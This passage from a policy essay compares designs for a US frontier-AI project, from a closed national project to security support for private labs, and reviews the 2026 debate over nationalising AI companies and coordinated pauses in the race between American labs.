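In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued against a single Western project. They would rather keep several. The government could supervise each lab without merging them. Researchers who disliked one employer could move to another, and a bad decision by one team would not stop all American progress. But supervision needs inspectors who understand the labs' work. Each inspector would learn secrets from several companies, so inspectors would be good targets for spies.

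Sharing the project with allies would make it easier to recruit British, Canadian or Japanese researchers, though not Chinese nationals. It might also strengthen chip controls by giving the Netherlands a stake in the project's success, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. But it would give hackers and spies more places to steal from. In 2016, hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the American F-35 fighter, from a small Australian contractor.

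Sharing the project with other countries might not reassure China either. In 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat to run communications satellites, with the Americans holding most of the votes. The Soviet Union set up a competing organisation in 1971. China could see a shared AI project as an alliance against it, though members less inclined to confrontation might restrain the United States.

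State security support for private labs would change the least. Agencies would help the labs test their defences and vet a few people, and most jobs could stay open to foreign researchers. China would see better security, but would not see it as a new bid for dominance. The labs would still put their models online and compete with each other.

The table compares these designs with a closed project. The scores are rough judgements, since nobody has tried most of these designs for frontier AI.

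| Design | Researchers lost | Foreign researchers excluded | Hostile response from rivals | Risk of losing secrets | End to domestic racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed single project | Many | Most | Strong | Lower for weights, still high for methods | Yes |
| Genesis Mission | Few | Few so far | Weak | Low, with little frontier work to steal | No |
| Apollo-style programme | Few | Some, in the guarded core | Moderate, mostly spending | High for methods | No |
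| Several supervised labs | Few | Depends on the vetting | Moderate | Moderate for weights, high for methods | Only with binding rules |
| Project shared with allies | Some | Mainly those from outside the alliance | Strong | Higher, with more places to attack | Yes, if the labs merge |
| Security support for private labs | Few | Few | Weak to moderate | Lower than now for weights | No |

Each milder design does better than the closed project on at least one of the four objections. The allied project does only slightly better, because it keeps most of the features that make a closed project threatening.

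### For and against nationalisation in 2026

The public debate in 2026 was mostly about who should own the labs. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize them without paying the owners. Readers had mistaken his earlier column for a call to bail out the industry, and one told him how much France had paid for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He answers that control of AI is a question of sovereignty and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to gain that control.

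Ackerman argues that the companies cannot be trusted, citing a bill Anthropic supports. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion of damage. He infers that the company finds smaller disasters acceptable. This is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not make lesser harm legal. His broader complaint, that a few unelected executives decide what risks everyone else must take, is harder to answer.

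The plan would face serious legal trouble. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. The plan would also be a very bad way to keep researchers, many of whom hold much of their wealth in company shares. Confiscation would take their savings just as the government asked them to stay.

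Adam Thierer takes the opposite position in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" versions in which the state takes shares or a cut of the profits. Both had supporters by June. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and Trump officials had reportedly discussed stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer argues that competing firms discover which ideas work, whereas officials would have to choose firms and techniques in advance. He would address AI's problems with general regulation or broad taxes.

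Japan's Fifth Generation project illustrates Thierer's concern, since its planners committed early to a kind of computer that few people wanted. But his argument is weaker where the market gives companies little reason to act. A lab that spends heavily on security bears the whole cost, while the country gets the benefit of keeping the lab's model from China. Thierer also groups together arrangements that would affect researchers very differently, because a lab's hiring rules matter more to them than who owns its shares.

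Gibbons wrote in September that the comparison with nuclear weapons obscures part of the danger. A president who orders a nuclear launch causes the deaths directly, whereas an AI company releases a model that other people later misuse. A government that thinks of AI as a bomb may therefore focus on building it first and guarding it, and pay too little attention to what happens after release. A closed project could avoid that problem by never releasing its best model, but only if private labs also stopped releasing theirs.

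Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and she sees power similarly concentrated among the leaders of the AI companies. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority. This is a problem for Ackerman's plan, because seizing the labs would take decisions away from a few executives but, without new checks, could give them all to one president.

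### What supporters would have to give up

Supporters of a closed project could more easily accept a milder design if it still provided tight security and ended racing between American labs. Security would be easier to provide. A private lab could keep its strongest model in a data centre that government experts helped to protect, and sell a weaker one to the public. This would protect the model's weights much better than the methods used to build it, so supporters who think methods decide the race would give up much of the security they want.

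Ending the race between American labs is harder without a merger, but a binding rule could do much of what a merger would do while leaving researchers where they are. Suppose three American labs are a month apart and the leader is six months ahead of China. If only the leader stops for three months to make its model safer, both domestic rivals overtake it, so it has a strong reason to continue. If a rule makes all three stop, their order does not change and the country is still three months ahead of China.

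A voluntary accord would probably not be enough, because each lab would worry that the others were cheating. Officials would need legal authority to order a pause, and they would need tests to decide when one was necessary. They would also have to check how labs used unreleased models, since a lab could obey a ban on releases and still use its best model to design the next one. Congress has not given the Super Intelligence Force any of these powers. Labs that wanted to coordinate a pause themselves might need protection from antitrust law, which Ferguson's commission helps to enforce. Congress gave research consortia some such protection in 1984.

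Milder designs would also leave the country's chips divided among competing companies, so they would not satisfy supporters who believe that winning depends on using all the chips in one enormous training run. The government could keep a merger as a last resort and prepare for it by building a secure site and giving some staff security clearances in advance. That would save time in an emergency, but China might see the empty site and conclude that the closed project had already begun.
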